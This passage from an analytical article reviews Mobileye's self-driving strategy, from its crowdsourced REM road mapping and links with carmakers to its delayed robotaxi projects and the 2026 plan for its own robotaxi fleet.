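Other companies make such maps with special vehicles that carry expensive sensors. Mobileye uses REM (Road Experience Management), which collects data from ordinary cars fitted with Mobileye chips. Each car picks out lanes and landmarks as it drives and sends a summary of about 10 kilobytes per kilometre, without any images. Mobileye's servers then combine the records of hundreds or thousands of cars on the same stretch of road. The combined records show where people drive when there are no lane markings, where they stop and how fast they usually go. They can also show which traffic light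 applies to which lane. If cars in one lane regularly set off when a certain light changes, that light probably applies to them.

In January 2021 cars were sending data on about 8 million km of road a day, which at 10 kilobytes per kilometre is only about 80 gigabytes. Shashua predicted that the figure would reach a billion kilometres a day in 2024. Mobileye almost certainly missed that target. According to Driving Vision News, it had collected a total of 56.6 billion miles (91 billion km) by January 2025, which is only three months' worth at the predicted rate. The coverage is still impressive, at more than 95% of roads in the United States and the European Union by Mobileye's count.

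Templeton has long favoured detailed maps. In *Cameras or Lasers?* he calls them hugely valuable and says that the cost of making them scales well. Replying to readers of *Elon Musk's war on LIDAR* (2019), he criticised Tesla for relying on maps that record the number of lanes but not their exact shape or the objects beside them. His example was a Tesla driver who died when Autopilot steered into a crash barrier beside an exit ramp. A reader, FKA, answered that most of the barrier had been missing that day, so a map showing it might have confused the car. Mobileye was updating its maps monthly in 2021 and wanted to get this down to minutes. Until it does, its cars must cope with roads that have changed since the last update, and Templeton thinks cameras are especially useful for this.

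### A large fleet in other companies' hands

By July 2026 carmakers had built more than 250 million vehicles with EyeQ chips, according to Mobileye's second-quarter results (2026). No robotaxi company has its technology in a comparable number of vehicles, but Mobileye does not control the cars that use its chips.

In April 2022, a reader commented under Templeton's 2021 post that Mobileye had been able to update its software over the air since 2019. Templeton did not dispute the date, but replied that Tesla's ability to update was "vastly more than any other car company or component maker", because Tesla controls the whole system, the update process and the data connection. He compared Tesla's ability to Waymo's and thought Tesla was ahead in some ways, since Waymo cannot access some internal parts of the cars it buys.

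Both of them could be right, because Mobileye can send out an update, but only through a carmaker that has its own tests and schedule and a brand to protect. Shashua later acknowledged this drawback in Mobileye's *Second Quarter 2026 Earnings Conference Call* (2026), when he told investors that he expected faster validation and software updates once the company was operating cars outside a carmaker's programme.

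### Carmakers and robotaxis

Mobileye once planned to launch robotaxis before selling self-driving systems for private cars. *Navigating the Winding Road Toward Driverless* (2019), which sets out Mobileye's strategy with Intel, argues that cost, regulation and scale would keep these systems out of private cars until robotaxis had matured. A robotaxi can earn back the cost of expensive sensors and needs permission and maps for only one city. Mobileye's *Robotaxis on the Road to the Fully Autonomous Future* (2020) repeated that robotaxis "must come first". Shashua hoped that from 2025 people would be able to buy a car that would drive them anywhere while they sat in the back.

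In *Analysis of MobilEye strategy in robocars* (2022), Templeton wrote that Mobileye had an "impressive portfolio of components" and was one of the few companies with a chance at both robotaxis and private cars. A year earlier, he had told a reader that Waymo was going straight to a full robotaxi service because it could afford to, while many other teams were starting with something smaller. Mobileye had a profitable driver-assistance business to support it in the meantime.

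Almost five years later, Mobileye could still succeed at both, but has not fully succeeded at either. Chauffeur, which will let drivers take their eyes off the road, is due in 2027 with Audi, and only for motorways. It will cost \$4,500 to \$6,000, against \$2,000 to \$2,500 for the next SuperVision. In its first-quarter 2026 results, Mobileye announced only the second customer for that SuperVision, the Indian carmaker Mahindra. For all of 2026, the company expected to deliver just under 60,000 SuperVision systems and more than 39 million EyeQ chips, so nearly all its sales to carmakers are still for simpler driver assistance.

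Shashua told investors in July that some carmakers would keep trying combinations of other suppliers until they saw a complete system working on the road at scale. Stellantis, for example, had given Mobileye a high-volume driver-assistance programme for 2027 and awarded a later, riskier one to competitors. Shashua presented this as a sign that carmakers trusted Mobileye where reliability mattered most. It also means Mobileye's standing with carmakers, which Templeton saw as a strength, has not yet won it much of the more advanced business.

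The robotaxi projects have slipped repeatedly. Baker reported in *Mobileye founder says robo-taxis are precursor to private self-driving vehicles* that Mobileye planned to launch in Tel Aviv with Volkswagen in 2022. In the 2021 talk, the promised launches were Jerusalem in 2022 and Osaka in 2023. In late 2025, Mobileye (2025) was still preparing to bring driverless robotaxis to market "beginning in 2026". A service in Dallas with the ride-hailing company Lyft and the Japanese conglomerate Marubeni was also due in 2026 but had not opened by June, according to Calcalist's *Mobileye enters robotaxi race with independent service plan* (2026). In Zagreb, the operator Verne switched from Mobileye to the Chinese company Pony.ai before its launch. The most advanced project, with Volkswagen's MOIA, had just begun carrying members of the public in Hamburg in July 2026, with safety drivers still in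 the cars.

### Mobileye's own robotaxi service

On 16 June 2026 Mobileye (2026) announced that it would run its own robotaxi service. It plans to put about 100 driverless cars into an American city during 2027 and, if they do well, to expand to about 17,000 over the following five years, which would mean nearly tripling its fleet every year. Waymo, the clear leader in the United States, was operating about 4,000 at the time of the announcement.

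Mobileye had earlier preferred not to own fleets. Shashua said on the July call that the obstacles had shrunk because vehicles ready for self-driving equipment were coming onto the market, fleet-management software had become easier to build, and the leading companies were growing more slowly than he had expected. He estimated that each car would bring in \$125,000 a year, cost less than \$100,000 fully equipped, and cost "a few tens of thousands" a year to run. If running costs were \$40,000 a year, a car would pay for itself in about 14 months; at \$100,000, it would take four years. Calcalist notes that Waymo reportedly still loses money on its rides, so the higher figure may be plausible.

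The cars themselves look affordable. At \$100,000 each, 17,000 of them would cost \$1.7 billion, while Mobileye has about \$1.3 billion in cash and expects its operations to bring in roughly \$350 million a year. Depots, cleaning, insurance and remote operators would cost extra.

The plan also puts at risk the relationships that Templeton singled out in 2021. The Next Web's *Mobileye puts self-driving tech in 230 million cars* (2026) notes that Mobileye will now compete with some of its customers. The company calls its service a complement to theirs. The Volkswagen partnership alone could put about 1,000 robotaxis on American roads by 2027, ten times as many as Mobileye's first fleet. Still, a carmaker choosing a supplier for the next decade may prefer one that doesn't compete with it.

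Shashua does not intend to lead the expansion. He announced on the July call that he would step down as chief executive once the company found a successor, and said that person should have experience running large operations. He plans to keep working on technology and strategy. According to Globes' *Amnon Shashua to step down as Mobileye CEO* (2026), he had been offered the post of chairman but had not decided whether to take it.
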